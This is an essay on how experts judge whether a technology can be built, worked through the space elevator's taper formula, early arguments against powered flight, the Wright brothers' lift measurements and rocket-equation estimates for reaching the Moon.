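# Judging whether a technology can be built before its science is understood

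## What a judgement of feasibility claims

A feasibility judgement is a claim, made before a technology exists, about whether people can build it and at what cost. Governments and investors want such judgements before they fund a project, and scientists often volunteer them. The judgement is routine when the theory is complete and the numbers are in a handbook, but hard when part of the theory is missing or nobody has measured an important number. Experts have a mixed record in the hard cases. They have called some machines impossible a few years before somebody built them, and have promised others that do not yet exist.

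The cases examined here are powered flight, spaceflight, the nuclear chain reaction, the critical mass of uranium (the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction), fusion, quantum computers and machine intelligence. In each, somebody wrote down a calculation before anyone knew the answer, so we can go back and find the assumption that decided the result. The cases are all famous, so they are not a neutral sample.

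An expert who says that a thing can or cannot be built may be making any of five claims:

1. Known law forbids it.
2. It is not ruled out. No known law forbids it, but nothing yet shows that anyone can do it.
3. It is possible in principle. A derivation from known law, a theorem with stated assumptions or an existing example shows that such a thing can be.
4. It has a calculated difficulty. A particular design needs so much mass, power, computing or some other resource.
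5. Somebody has built it.

People most often confuse possibility in principle with calculated difficulty. A physicist may show that a structure could stand, while an engineer calculates that it would take more steel than the planet contains. Their findings are compatible, but an outsider will think they disagree if one says "possible" and the other says "impossible".

### A cable from the ground to orbit

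A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so stays over one spot. If a cable hung from there to the ground, with a counterweight further out to keep it taut, cabins could climb it into space without rockets. The Leningrad engineer Yuri Artsutanov published the idea in 1960, and Clarke, in *The Space Elevator* (1981), counted at least half a dozen people who seem to have invented it independently. One of them, the American engineer Jerome Pearson, calculated in *The orbital tower* (1975) how thick the cable would have to be.

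The trouble is the cable's own weight. Each slice has to hold up everything below it, so an efficient cable gets thicker on the way up, and the extra thickness is more weight for the slices above. Write A for the area of a cut across the cable, ρ for the material's density, σ for its strength (the pull it can bear per unit of area) and g for the net downward pull on a kilogram at a given height. A short length dr adds a weight of ρgA dr. To keep every slice at the same stress, the area must grow by dA = (ρ/σ)gA dr. Growth in proportion to what is already there is exponential growth, and adding it up from the ground to geostationary orbit gives the taper ratio, the area at the top divided by the area at the bottom:

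taper ratio = exp(density × 4.85 × 10^7 J/kg ÷ strength)

The constant is the energy needed to raise one kilogram from the ground to geostationary height, less the energy supplied by the Earth's rotation. It depends only on the Earth's mass, radius and rate of spin, so no engineering advance can reduce it. With the values listed in *Non-Equatorial Uniform-Stress Space Elevators* (Gassend, 2025), gravity accounts for 5.31 × 10^7 joules per kilogram and rotation takes off 0.46 × 10^7, which leaves 4.84 × 10^7. Pearson's rounded coefficient gives 4.85 × 10^7.

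That leaves the material. Pugno's *On the Strength of the Carbon Nanotube-Based Space Elevator Cable* gives the figures for strong steel, Kevlar and ideal carbon nanotubes (cylinders of carbon atoms a few nanometres wide), and *The Spaceline* (2019) gives those for ordinary steel.

| Material | Density (kg/m³) | Strength (GPa) | Exponent | Taper ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steel | 8,000 | 0.5 | 776 | 10^337 |
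| Strong steel | 7,900 | 5 | 77 | 10^33 |
| Kevlar | 1,440 | 3.6 | 19 | 2.6 × 10^8 |
| Ideal carbon nanotube | 1,300 | 100 | 0.63 | 1.9 |

Suppose the cable has a cross-section of one square millimetre at the ground. At the top, a cable of ideal nanotube needs a cross-section of less than two square millimetres, while one of strong steel would have to be some 36 billion kilometres across, about four times the width of Neptune's orbit. The physical law and the planet are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the material's strength divided by its density. The required area depends exponentially on that ratio, which is why a 120-fold improvement in it makes such a large difference.

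A number like this is the decisive parameter of a feasibility calculation, meaning the unmeasured number on which the answer mostly depends. The uncertainty hardly matters for steel. Pearson took a stainless steel that could hang 50 km under its own weight before snapping, and calculated a taper of e^99, or about 10^43. This is ten orders of magnitude larger than the taper for Pugno's steel, but the conclusion is the same.

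The uncertainty matters a great deal for carbon, because nobody has made a long carbon cable and tested its strength. Single nanotubes exceed 100 GPa, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues report in *Carbon nanotube fibers with dynamic strength up to 14 GPa* that fibres spun from them had stayed below 10 GPa, and that their own best fibre held 8.2 GPa under a slow pull. The 14 GPa in the title is the strength under sudden impact, which matters little for a cable that has to hang for years. If the 8.2 GPa fibre were as light as Pugno's ideal nanotube, the taper would be about 2,200.

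Pugno had expected a shortfall, because a cable of that size must contain defects. He estimated from his models that the cable would lose at least 70 per cent of its theoretical strength, and concluded that the cable as then designed would "surely break". The formula supports the narrower conclusion that a design relying on the full strength would fail. A loss of exactly 70 per cent leaves 30 GPa, and the taper rises from 1.9 to about 8. The cable then weighs roughly four times as much, which is a serious problem for launching it, but a far smaller one than in the steel case.

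Loose statements of the strength requirement hide all this. *Just one cable now stands between us and space elevators, say scientists* (Bentley, 2026) states that the cable must be 50 times stronger than steel. If the comparison is with ordinary steel, the cable needs a strength of 25 GPa, which would give a carbon cable a taper of about 12. The requirement rises to 250 GPa with Pugno's steel, far above anything in the table.

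Even the International Space Elevator Consortium (ISEC), which promotes the idea, holds that today's technology could supply every part except the cable. ISEC's *Space Elevator Tether Materials* reports that nobody can yet make a suitable material at the quality needed. ISEC now favours graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Its *June-July 2026 Newsletter* gives the strength of a single perfect sheet as 130 GPa, but stacked sheets test weaker because they slide over one another. ISEC proposes welding the layers together with diamond-like bonds. So the cable is possible in principle, and its calculated difficulty is modest if a long cable can keep a good part of the strength of its smallest pieces, but nobody knows whether it can.

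### What a law can forbid

A perpetual-motion machine, which would keep delivering work with no supply of energy, fails for a different kind of reason. Energy is conserved, so a machine that returns to its starting state cannot have given out more energy than it took in. This is true whatever the machine's design or materials, so neither a new design nor a better material could make it work.

People are too quick to claim that physics forbids a technology. When four American oceanographers proposed an orbital cable in *Science* in 1966, the scientist James Shea replied that it was "theoretically impossible". By Clarke's account, Shea's objection concerned sideways speed. A load resting on the equator moves east at about 1,700 km/h, and at geostationary height it must move at about 11,000 km/h. A rigid spoke could push it up to that speed, but Shea did not see how a flexible cable could. It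 can because its foot is fixed to the Earth, which swings the load round as an arm swings a sling and loses an imperceptible amount of its own spin. Shea was right that the load has to gain speed, but he misunderstood how the machine would work, which is the first error to check for when someone says that physics forbids something.

The opposite error is to treat the absence of a prohibition as evidence that a technology can be built. Clarke reported a calculation that a crystal of solid hydrogen could hang 9,118 km under its own weight at surface gravity. The orbital cable needs only 4,960 km by the same measure, because gravity weakens with height. Experimenters had made such a crystal at half a million atmospheres, but whether it would survive once the pressure was released was speculation. No known law ruled out a hydrogen cable, but the same is true of many things that will never exist,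 and nothing showed that anyone could make one.

### Three ways to show that a thing is possible

The case for the orbital cable is derived from known physical laws. Pearson concluded from the taper formula that in theory any material would do, given enough taper, and Clarke suggested chewing gum, with the warning that the cable would probably outweigh the universe. A derivation of this kind doesn't establish what the cable would cost or whether the derivation's own assumptions hold at the scale it requires. Here they do not. The steel cable described above would be a million times wider than it is long and would outweigh the Sun tens of millions of times over. The formula includes only the Earth's gravity, so it stops applying long before the cable reaches that size, and some materials that the formula allows would not work in practice.

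A theorem can also establish that something is possible decades before anyone knows how to do it. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that messages can cross a noisy line with as few errors as one likes, if they are sent below a certain rate. His proof averaged over random codes and did not provide a practical one, and engineers did not get close to the limit until the 1990s.

A theorem, including a proof of impossibility, also applies to a real case only if its assumptions fit that case. Physicists once had a sound argument that two-dimensional crystals were unstable and could not exist, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, which is a two-dimensional crystal. The example came up in the comments on *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), a post in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for examples of scientific pessimism that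 proved wrong even though it was the best reading of the evidence at the time. Two readers gave different explanations of why the proof was valid but did not rule out graphene. One said it held for crystals of infinite size, whereas real sheets are finite. The other thought it was right about loose sheets, which curl up, and said people had forgotten that a sheet can be laid on a backing.

Another kind of evidence is an existence proof, which is something already in nature or the laboratory that does what the technology is meant to do. Birds, for example, are an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. This kind of evidence is the hardest to dispute, because no hidden assumption can change the fact that birds fly. But it doesn't show how to copy the thing or whether a copy will work at another size. A nanotube that bears 100 GPa proves only that a nanotube can be that strong. In Pugno's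 description, the tubes are about 100 nanometres long and the cable about 100,000 kilometres, a difference of fifteen orders of magnitude. Pugno pointed out that nobody has ever made a large glass cable as strong as a glass whisker.

### Bounds, and who has to prove what

A design that works on paper puts an upper bound on the difficulty of a job, and another method may be easier. Pearson calculated that a cable with a taper of ten would take about 24,000 flights of an advanced space shuttle if rockets carried all of it up, but he added that a thin first strand could haul up much of the rest. Artsutanov had already planned to start with a cable of about 900 tons, which would lift two tons at a time and be used to thicken itself a thousandfold. This method needs fewer rocket flights without any change in the physics, so the figure of 24,000 applies to only one way of building an orbital cable.

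A lower bound is a claim that every design needs at least a certain amount, and it is far harder to establish, but the taper formula does give one. A cable under the same stress along its whole length wastes no material, so no other cable that simply hangs from geostationary orbit to the ground can have a smaller ratio of pull at the top to pull at the bottom. This rules out steel for hanging cables, whatever their design.

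Showing that the original hanging cable would fail does not rule out other designs. Moravec (1977), in *A Non-Synchronous Orbital Skyhook*, analysed a satellite with two long cables that turns as it orbits, like two spokes of a wheel rolling along the equator, and chose its size to minimise the taper. *The Spaceline* describes a cable that hangs from the Moon towards the Earth and stops short of the ground. Existing fibres such as Kevlar are strong enough for it, but a rocket would still have to carry the load up to the lower end. Neither scheme does quite the same job as the original, and Clarke thought the atmosphere made Moravec's unlikely, but the bound on the original applies to neither.

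Proving that a thing can be built therefore differs from proving that it cannot. One design is enough to show that it can be built, but every part of that design has to work. Pearson had to deal with buckling and with resonance from the Moon's tides as well as with strength, and Pugno raised the problem of defects three decades later. Someone who says that it cannot be built may ignore the details of any one design but has to rule out all of them, which only a law or a true lower bound can do. Most pessimists have neither, and rely on having found that each of several designs fails. This is evidence, and it can be strong, depending on how widely they searched and how far short the best design fell. Another attempt is reasonable if that design fell short by a factor of two, but a factor of 10^33 means that a different material or machine is needed.

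## Powered flight, 1888–1903

In 1888 the American geologist Joseph Le Conte used birds, the existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, to argue that nobody could build a flying machine. The argument, as Popular Science's *A Flying Machine* sets it out, goes like this:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Natural selection has worked on the bird for ages and has never got past that weight.
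2. A flying animal is far more effective than any machine we can hope to make, so a successful machine cannot weigh more than 50 pounds either.
3. A machine with its fuel and engineer cannot weigh less than 300 or 400 pounds.
4. A machine that raises, sustains and propels itself is therefore physically impossible.

Le Conte added that a bird's brain weighs perhaps an ounce, while the man who steers a machine weighs 150 pounds. He was using the bird as a biological anchor, a measurement from living things used to estimate what a machine would need to do the same job. Later forecasters similarly used the brain to estimate how much computing power machine intelligence needs.

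Le Conte was right about the weight of the machine. The Wright brothers' Flyer, which made the first powered flights with a man aboard in 1903, weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. The 50-pound limit is a fair description of living birds, though palaeontologists now think that the largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles of the dinosaurs' time, weighed several times as much. The argument failed because it relied on the false claim that no machine could outdo an animal. A bird may well be the better flyer in most respects, but its weight limit comes largely from power. It uses the same wings for lift and thrust, and big wings beat slowly, so a heavy bird gets less power from each pound of muscle. A machine can have a fixed wing for lift and a propeller that turns as fast as the engine will drive it.

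Engines were also better than Le Conte allowed. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* described a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and gave slightly more than one horsepower, and pointed out that a wild goose often weighs more. These figures flatter the engine, because the power calculation assumes full steam pressure on the piston throughout and ignores friction, and the weight excludes water and fuel. Even so, the engine gave little support to the claim that muscle would always outperform machines.

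Le Conte reconsidered in 1894 and moved towards the right answer, after Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution published experiments on plates driven through the air. Langley had found that, friction aside, a faster plate needs less power to hold up the same weight. But Le Conte was relying on partly unsound evidence. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright later judged many of Langley's conclusions about small angles "little better than guesswork".

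### The square and the cube

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the best-known case against the flying machine in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He argued that a larger copy of a machine that flies would be less effective for its weight. If every length grows by a factor s, the weight grows as s³ but the wing area only as s², so each square foot of wing has to carry s times as much. A copy twice the size weighs eight times as much and has four times the wing area, so it is half as effective for its weight. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest one possible, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

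He repeated the argument in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, and again in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. In these later versions the watchmaker's machine carries a button. If the machine weighs m and the button weighs b, the wings lift m + b. Doubling every dimension gives four times the lift, 4(m + b), but the machine alone now weighs 8m, leaving 4(b − m) for the load. If the button weighs less than the machine, the larger copy cannot lift its own weight.

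The arithmetic holds only if both machines fly at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed as well as with area, so a larger copy can still fly if it goes faster. A copy s times the size has to carry s times as much weight on each square foot of wing, so it has to fly √s times as fast. A machine twice the size needs 1.4 times the speed, and one a hundred times the size needs ten times.

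Flying faster takes more power. If the copy has the same ratio of lift to drag, its drag grows with its weight, as s³. Power is drag times speed, so it grows as s³ × √s, and a machine of twice the size needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb reckoned that an engine of double size would give more than four times the power but less than eight. An inventor who enlarged everything in proportion, including the engine, would therefore eventually fail. The Wrights had met this problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. They had the right idea, though their later estimate that a machine of twice the size needs eight times the power was somewhat too low.

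The square-cube law therefore sets a requirement for power per pound of engine, and engineers were already meeting it. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* records the aviation pioneer Octave Chanute's introduction to Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture to engineers, in which Chanute gave the latest figures as about 10 pounds per horsepower for steam engines and 12½ to 15 for gas engines. The Wrights designed their Flyer around an eight-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower, which was far heavier for its power than the best engines of 1901.

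The law also does not apply to a change of design. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could in effect combine many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true", and that he meant the law only for machines of different sizes built on the same model. This concession reduces the law from a limit on flying machines to a limit on one way of scaling them up.

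### Landing, metal and the record of failure

In the text that Project Gutenberg reproduces, Newcomb explained that a slightly tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and that a plane ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. But he did not think anyone could land at such a speed. He reasoned that only speed holds the machine up, so a pilot who slows down begins to fall, and one who stops "falls a dead mass". He thought an engine failure would be fatal for the same reason, whereas a steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes.

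Newcomb's argument was weakest on speed. The speed a machine needs to fly depends on its wing area relative to its weight, and Newcomb had given his machine only 100 square feet of wing. The Flyer had about five times that, and made its first flight at a little over 45 feet per second through the air. It was heading into a strong wind, so it passed over the ground at only ten. A machine without power can also glide rather than drop, keeping up its speed by losing height. The Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902, a year before Newcomb's second article, in a machine with no engine. Newcomb was right that flying would be dangerous, though. Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Percy Pilcher in Britain had already died in gliders.

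Newcomb calculated the difficulty of one design and reported it as a requirement for a new metal or a new force. In 1901 he said we might hope for a man-carrying machine if we had a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. With a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, the sheet could have a density of no more than about 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, slightly less than aluminium's. No metal that light is stiff enough at one millimetre. The Wrights instead stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires, so that most of the stiffness came from the shape of the structure. Their wings covered about an eighth of the area that Newcomb had specified.

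Newcomb also argued from history. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years, and he thought that problems left unsolved for many generations were seldom solved without some wholly new discovery. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had tried for centuries before they proved it impossible. No one had proved flight impossible, however, and the case against it rested on failed attempts, most of them made without a light engine.

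In 1901 Newcomb declined to say yes or no on whether flight was possible, although he ended by saying he had "shown" that carrying even one man would take some new metal or new force. He was more careful in the *Independent* of October 1903, where he followed the comparison with the circle by writing "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Simon Newcomb*). He even thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. Readers still took the article as pessimistic, and a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, called the outlook "very gloomy".

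Newcomb was much bolder in his 1906 book. He explained in the preface that the essay came mainly from the *Independent* and partly from the magazine that had printed the 1901 article (Newcomb, 1906). In the revised text he dropped the disclaimer and changed "quite likely" to "not impossible". He now wrote that it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact can be, that no known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable flying machine. He did not claim a proof in 1903, but he came close to claiming one in June 1906, when the Wrights had been flying for two and a half years.

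### The Wrights' lift calculation

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and began by trusting the published science. The formula they used, which NASA still teaches, was:

lift = k × area × speed² × lift coefficient

Lift is in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The number k, called Smeaton's coefficient after the English engineer John Smeaton, is the force in pounds on a one-square-foot flat plate that meets the air head-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient is the wing's lift divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and angle to the wind.

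The standard value of k was 0.005. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that other people had derived it from Smeaton's work and that it went unquestioned for almost 150 years. "Unquestioned" is too strong, because NASA gives a range of published values from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the Wrights themselves complained that recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent. The modern value follows from the density of air and the measured drag of a flat plate:

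k = ½ × 1.28 × 0.00237 × (88/60)² ≈ 0.0033

Here 1.28 is the plate's drag coefficient, 0.00237 is the density of air in slugs per cubic foot, and 88/60 converts miles per hour into feet per second.

The Flyer illustrates the effect of the error. It had about 510 square feet of wing, flew at about 30 miles per hour and weighed about 750 pounds. Area times speed squared is 510 × 900 = 459,000. Multiplying by k gives 2,295 pounds with the old value and 1,515 pounds with the corrected one. The lift coefficient is the fraction of that force the wing must supply.

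| | k = 0.005 | k = 0.0033 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift coefficient needed to carry 750 lb | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Lift of the Flyer's wings if the coefficient is 0.5 | 1,150 lb | 760 lb |
| Wing area needed for 750 lb if the coefficient is 0.5 | 330 sq ft | 505 sq ft |

With the inherited value of k, a designer would have expected nearly 400 pounds more lift than the machine would produce. A machine with the 330 square feet of wing that the old value called for could still have flown, but it would have needed a speed of about 37 miles per hour. That is a serious error for a builder with a small engine, but it does not show that flight is impossible. Lift is proportional to k, so an error of a factor of 1.5 in k causes an error of the same factor in lift. In the taper formula for an orbital cable, strength appears in an exponent, so the same error in the strength of steel would change the result by about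 eleven orders of magnitude.

The brothers found the error because their gliders flew badly. They had designed the 1901 machine to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, with the wings tilted at five degrees. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself in that wind, even at a much steeper angle. Correcting k lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, which explains much of the shortfall. The rest had to come from the lift coefficients, which the brothers had taken from Lilienthal's tables.

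### Fifty years

Wilbur lost confidence that summer. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were flying two years after that forecast. In the version of the remark in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he added that he had distrusted himself and "avoided all predictions" ever since. Wilbur was recalling the forecast seven years later to amuse an audience, but his account fits the brothers' description of the 1901 experiments as "far from encouraging".

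In May 1900 Wilbur had written to Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". Nothing in the 1901 results contradicted that belief, but he now thought flight would be harder to achieve. The brothers had come to think that everyone's calculations were unreliable and that all the experimenters were "groping in the dark". With bad tables, each new wing was a guess that someone had to test by building it at full size and risking his life on it. Fifty years may have been a reasonable estimate of how long success would take this way.

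### Measuring instead of guessing

In the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel, a box through which a fan blows a steady stream of air. Inside, a balance compared the lift of a model wing with the force on a flat plate. Because both were in the same wind, the balance gave the lift coefficient directly, without the brothers needing to know k or the exact wind speed. They calculated k separately, using their glider flights, and got about 0.0033.

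The Wrights tabulated nearly 50 surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half degrees. Lilienthal's numbers turned out to be right for his own wings, which were short with curved outlines. The Wrights had gone wrong by applying them to their long, narrow rectangular wings.

A square plate appeared to receive more force at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted all earlier measurements and made the Wright brothers doubt their apparatus. To check the result, they made a weather-vane from two plates set at 80 degrees to each other, so that each met the wind at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into it. The vane behaved as their new tables predicted. A slight turn put one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41, and the greater force on the plate at 39 swung the vane further round until the forces balanced again at about 30 and 50 degrees.

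The Wrights designed their 1902 glider from their own tables, and it performed as they had calculated. They could now design a powered machine on paper and expect their calculations to hold. Propellers were harder, because marine engineers had used them for a century without a theory of how they worked. The Wrights treated each blade as a wing travelling along a spiral and applied their tables to it. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than those of Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim.

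The Wrights still had little power to spare. Chanute warned them that driving machinery usually lost about 20 per cent of an engine's power. They had allowed for five, and the difference would have used up their whole reserve. They hung bags of sand from a drive chain to measure the friction and got five per cent again. The engine, which they had built themselves, settled at 12 horsepower instead of the eight they had planned for, so they could strengthen the machine and raise its weight from 600 pounds to 750.

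### Control

Neither Le Conte nor Newcomb paid much attention to balance, which had defeated almost every experimenter. Chanute had told the engineers in 1901 that stability was the problem left to solve before anyone could put a motor on a flying machine. Lilienthal kept his glider level by swinging his body from side to side. The Wrights rejected this method with a scaling argument of their own. Gusts push harder on a larger wing and in a stronger wind, but the pilot's weight stays the same and he can shift it only so far. They therefore made wings that the pilot could twist, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The correcting force then came from the wind on the wings, so it grew along with the disturbance.

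The Wright brothers had no published theory of how a twisted wing would behave in free flight. In 1901 the side with the steeper angle sometimes sank when it should have risen. Its extra drag slowed it, and it lost more lift from the lower speed than it gained from the angle. A fixed vertical tail made the problem worse. They solved it with a movable rudder that moved together with the twisting of the wings, and this worked in the glides of 1902, some of them into winds of 36 miles per hour.

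On 17 December 1903, at Kill Devil Hill in North Carolina, the Flyer rose from level ground under its own power and stayed up for 12 seconds. The fourth flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against the wind. In 1904 the Wrights' machine sometimes tipped over sideways while circling, whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully fix the problem until the end of September 1905.

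## Rockets to the Moon, 1903–1945

The Wrights had to measure the lift of wings before they could trust a design on paper. Spaceflight needed no such discovery because rockets obey Newton's laws of motion, which physicists had known for two centuries. Some experts were still wrong by enormous factors, in one case by about a million.

In 1903, the year the Wrights flew, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic theory of rocket flight in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*. He began by ruling out guns. To send a shell 300 km up, a gun with a 300-metre barrel would have to accelerate it so hard that everything inside would weigh 1,001 times as much as usual. A rocket can build up speed over several minutes, so he proposed a crewed rocket burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen.

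### The rocket equation

Suppose a rocket of mass m drifts in empty space and throws out a little burnt gas, of mass dm, at a speed c relative to itself. The total momentum cannot change, so the rocket gains a speed dv such that m dv = c dm. The same puff of gas gives a larger gain when the rocket is lighter. Adding up the gains from the full rocket to the empty one gives

speed gained = c × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

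where ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio that a journey requires:

full mass ÷ empty mass = exp(speed gained ÷ c)

The Earth's mass and radius fix the escape speed from its surface at 11.2 km/s, so the decisive parameter is the exhaust speed c. It appears in an exponent, as strength did in the formula for the orbital cable.

Estimates of the exhaust speed c varied widely. *Time* magazine reported that Alexander Klemin, director of the Daniel Guggenheim School of Aeronautics, put it at 3,000 to 4,000 feet per second, or roughly 1 km/s. The writer Arthur C. Clarke assumed 3.3 km/s in a 1945 article, according to the forum thread *Numbers in the appendix of Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 classic paper*. Clarke's textbook *Interplanetary Flight* (1950), excerpted at length in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2015), gives 2.25 km/s for the German V-2 missile and about 4.5 km/s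 as the practical limit for chemical fuels. Tsiolkovsky's figure of 5.7 km/s is the speed the exhaust would reach if all the heat of burning hydrogen turned into motion.

| Exhaust speed (km/s) | Basis | Mass ratio for 11.2 km/s | Propellant as share of full mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Klemin's estimate, rounded | 73,000 | 99.999% |
| 2.25 | V-2 | 145 | 99.3% |
| 3.3 | Clarke's assumption in 1945 | 30 | 96.6% |
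| 4.5 | Practical limit for chemical fuels | 12 | 91.7% |
| 5.7 | Tsiolkovsky's theoretical maximum | 7 | 86% |

The highest exhaust speed in Klemin's range is only a third higher than the lowest, but it cuts the required mass ratio from about 209,000 to 9,800. Escape would have seemed hopeless to someone judging by the rockets of the day, but only difficult to someone judging by the chemistry.

The equation leaves out gravity, which reduces a rocket's speed by about 0.6 km/s for every minute of vertical climb. Tsiolkovsky pointed out that a rocket whose thrust equals its weight hangs still until the fuel runs out, and then falls. If the engines alone would give an acceleration p, and gravitational acceleration is g, the rocket gains only a fraction 1 − g/p of the speed it would gain in empty space. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s and thrust held at six times the rocket's weight, the mass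 ratio for escape rises from 12 to 20. With thrust at twice the weight it rises to 145, as it would if the exhaust speed were halved. These figures overstate the loss, because gravity weakens with height and a real rocket soon tilts towards the horizontal, but a slow climb still takes much more fuel.

Clarke thought a mass ratio of 20 was impracticable for a single rocket, because it leaves only 5 per cent of the take-off weight for tanks, engines and payload together. A step rocket avoids this problem by dropping its empty tanks and engines on the way. In *The BIS Lunar Spaceship*, the British Interplanetary Society gives round numbers for a journey that needs 16 km/s in all. Each of four stages adds about 4 km/s by burning propellant that makes up three-quarters of the rocket's mass at ignition. If the empty stage makes up another 15 per cent, 10 per cent is left to carry on. After four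 stages, only one ten-thousandth of the take-off weight remains, so the rocket must be very large.

### Pushing against nothing

In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919), the American physicist Robert Goddard calculated the smallest rocket that could lift a load to a given height, including the effects of gravity and air resistance. He also suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon. In January 1920 the *New York Times* responded with an editorial, *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*. Its writer accepted the rocket as a way to explore the upper air, but thought that beyond the atmosphere it would need "something better than a vacuum against which to react".

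A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the derivation above does not involve air. The editorial writer had misunderstood how the machine works, as James Shea did with the orbital cable. According to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, the *Times* corrected the error the day after Apollo 11 took off for the Moon in July 1969. Other critics said that the rocket would glow red-hot for most of the first hundred miles. Goddard replied in *Scientific American* in 1921 that he had chosen the speed at each height to minimize the starting mass, which meant staying under 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles, where the air is thick.

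In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton mistakenly called the proposal to send a rocket to the Moon "basically impossible". He calculated that a gram moving at seven miles per second has an energy of 15,180 calories, while nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that the explosive had only a tenth of the energy needed to lift itself away from the Earth. Arthur C. Clarke refuted this argument in a 1962 essay, which is reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017).

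His arithmetic was right, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape along with the payload. Fuel can burn near the Earth and stay there, which allows many grams of it to give their energy to one gram of payload. Ten grams of nitroglycerine hold enough energy, though a rocket would need more than that because the exhaust carries much of the energy away. At 1,500 calories per gram and perfect efficiency, the exhaust speed is 3.5 km/s, which gives a mass ratio of 24. At the 50 per cent efficiency that Goddard hoped to get from smokeless powder, the ratio would be 87, which is too high for one stage but achievable with several.

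Clarke also criticised Bickerton's choice of explosive, correctly noting that kerosene and liquid oxygen release more energy for their weight than nitroglycerine. But a better fuel would not have changed Bickerton's conclusion. Even Tsiolkovsky's hydrogen and oxygen release only 3,825 calories per gram, a quarter of what Bickerton required, so every chemical fuel fails his test. The website's editor adds that Bickerton was discussing a gun, but the argument would still fail, because a gun's powder stays behind as well.

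In 1935, after the argument's author had died, the New Zealand newspaper column *Random Notes* repeated the figure of just over 15,000 calories and reported that experts knew of no suitable propellant. In 1959 the rocket that launched the Soviet probe Luna 2 burned several hundred tons of kerosene and oxygen, most of which did not travel far from Russia, and put about half a ton on the Moon.

### A million tons for one pound

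The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell understood that a rocket does not have to lift all its fuel to the Moon. But in the *Philosophical Magazine* for January 1941 he concluded, after several pages of analysis, that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke estimated that the true figure, with 1962 technology, was very roughly one ton per pound.

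According to Clarke, Campbell's mathematics was impeccable but his assumptions were wrong. He chose a flight path that wasted energy, and he assumed an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel near the ground, holding itself up. Clarke did not report what exhaust speed Campbell used, but the rocket equation can be used to work out the exhaust speed behind a fuel estimate. Time, for instance, reported after the war that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth. That is a mass ratio of 81, which implies an assumed exhaust speed of about 2.5 km/s, close to the V-2's.

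Campbell's figure of a million tons for a pound is a ratio of 2.2 billion, whose natural logarithm is 21.5. If we ignore the weight of tanks and engines, his journey required a total speed change of 21.5 times the exhaust speed, or 48 km/s with the V-2's exhaust. Clarke's pessimistic figure for the round trip, in which the rocket does all its braking with its engines, was only 32 km/s. For that speed change, Campbell's ratio implies an exhaust speed of only about 1.5 km/s. He must have assumed a poor engine, a very wasteful path, or some of both.

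The natural logarithm of Clarke's ratio, one ton per pound, is 7.7, so Campbell's exponent was too large by a factor of only 2.8. An exhaust speed 1.4 times too low and a path requiring twice the necessary change in speed would together be enough to produce that error, and neither mistake seems outrageous by itself. In the Wrights' lift formula, the same errors would have changed the answer by a factor of less than three.

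Others published far lower estimates at the time. In 1938 the British Interplanetary Society designed a 1,000-tonne ship to take three people to the Moon and bring half a tonne home, a ratio of 2,000. The newspaper report *Rocket Ship Plans* described a 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin, a ratio of 250. Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes at take-off and brought back a capsule of about five tonnes, a ratio of roughly 600.

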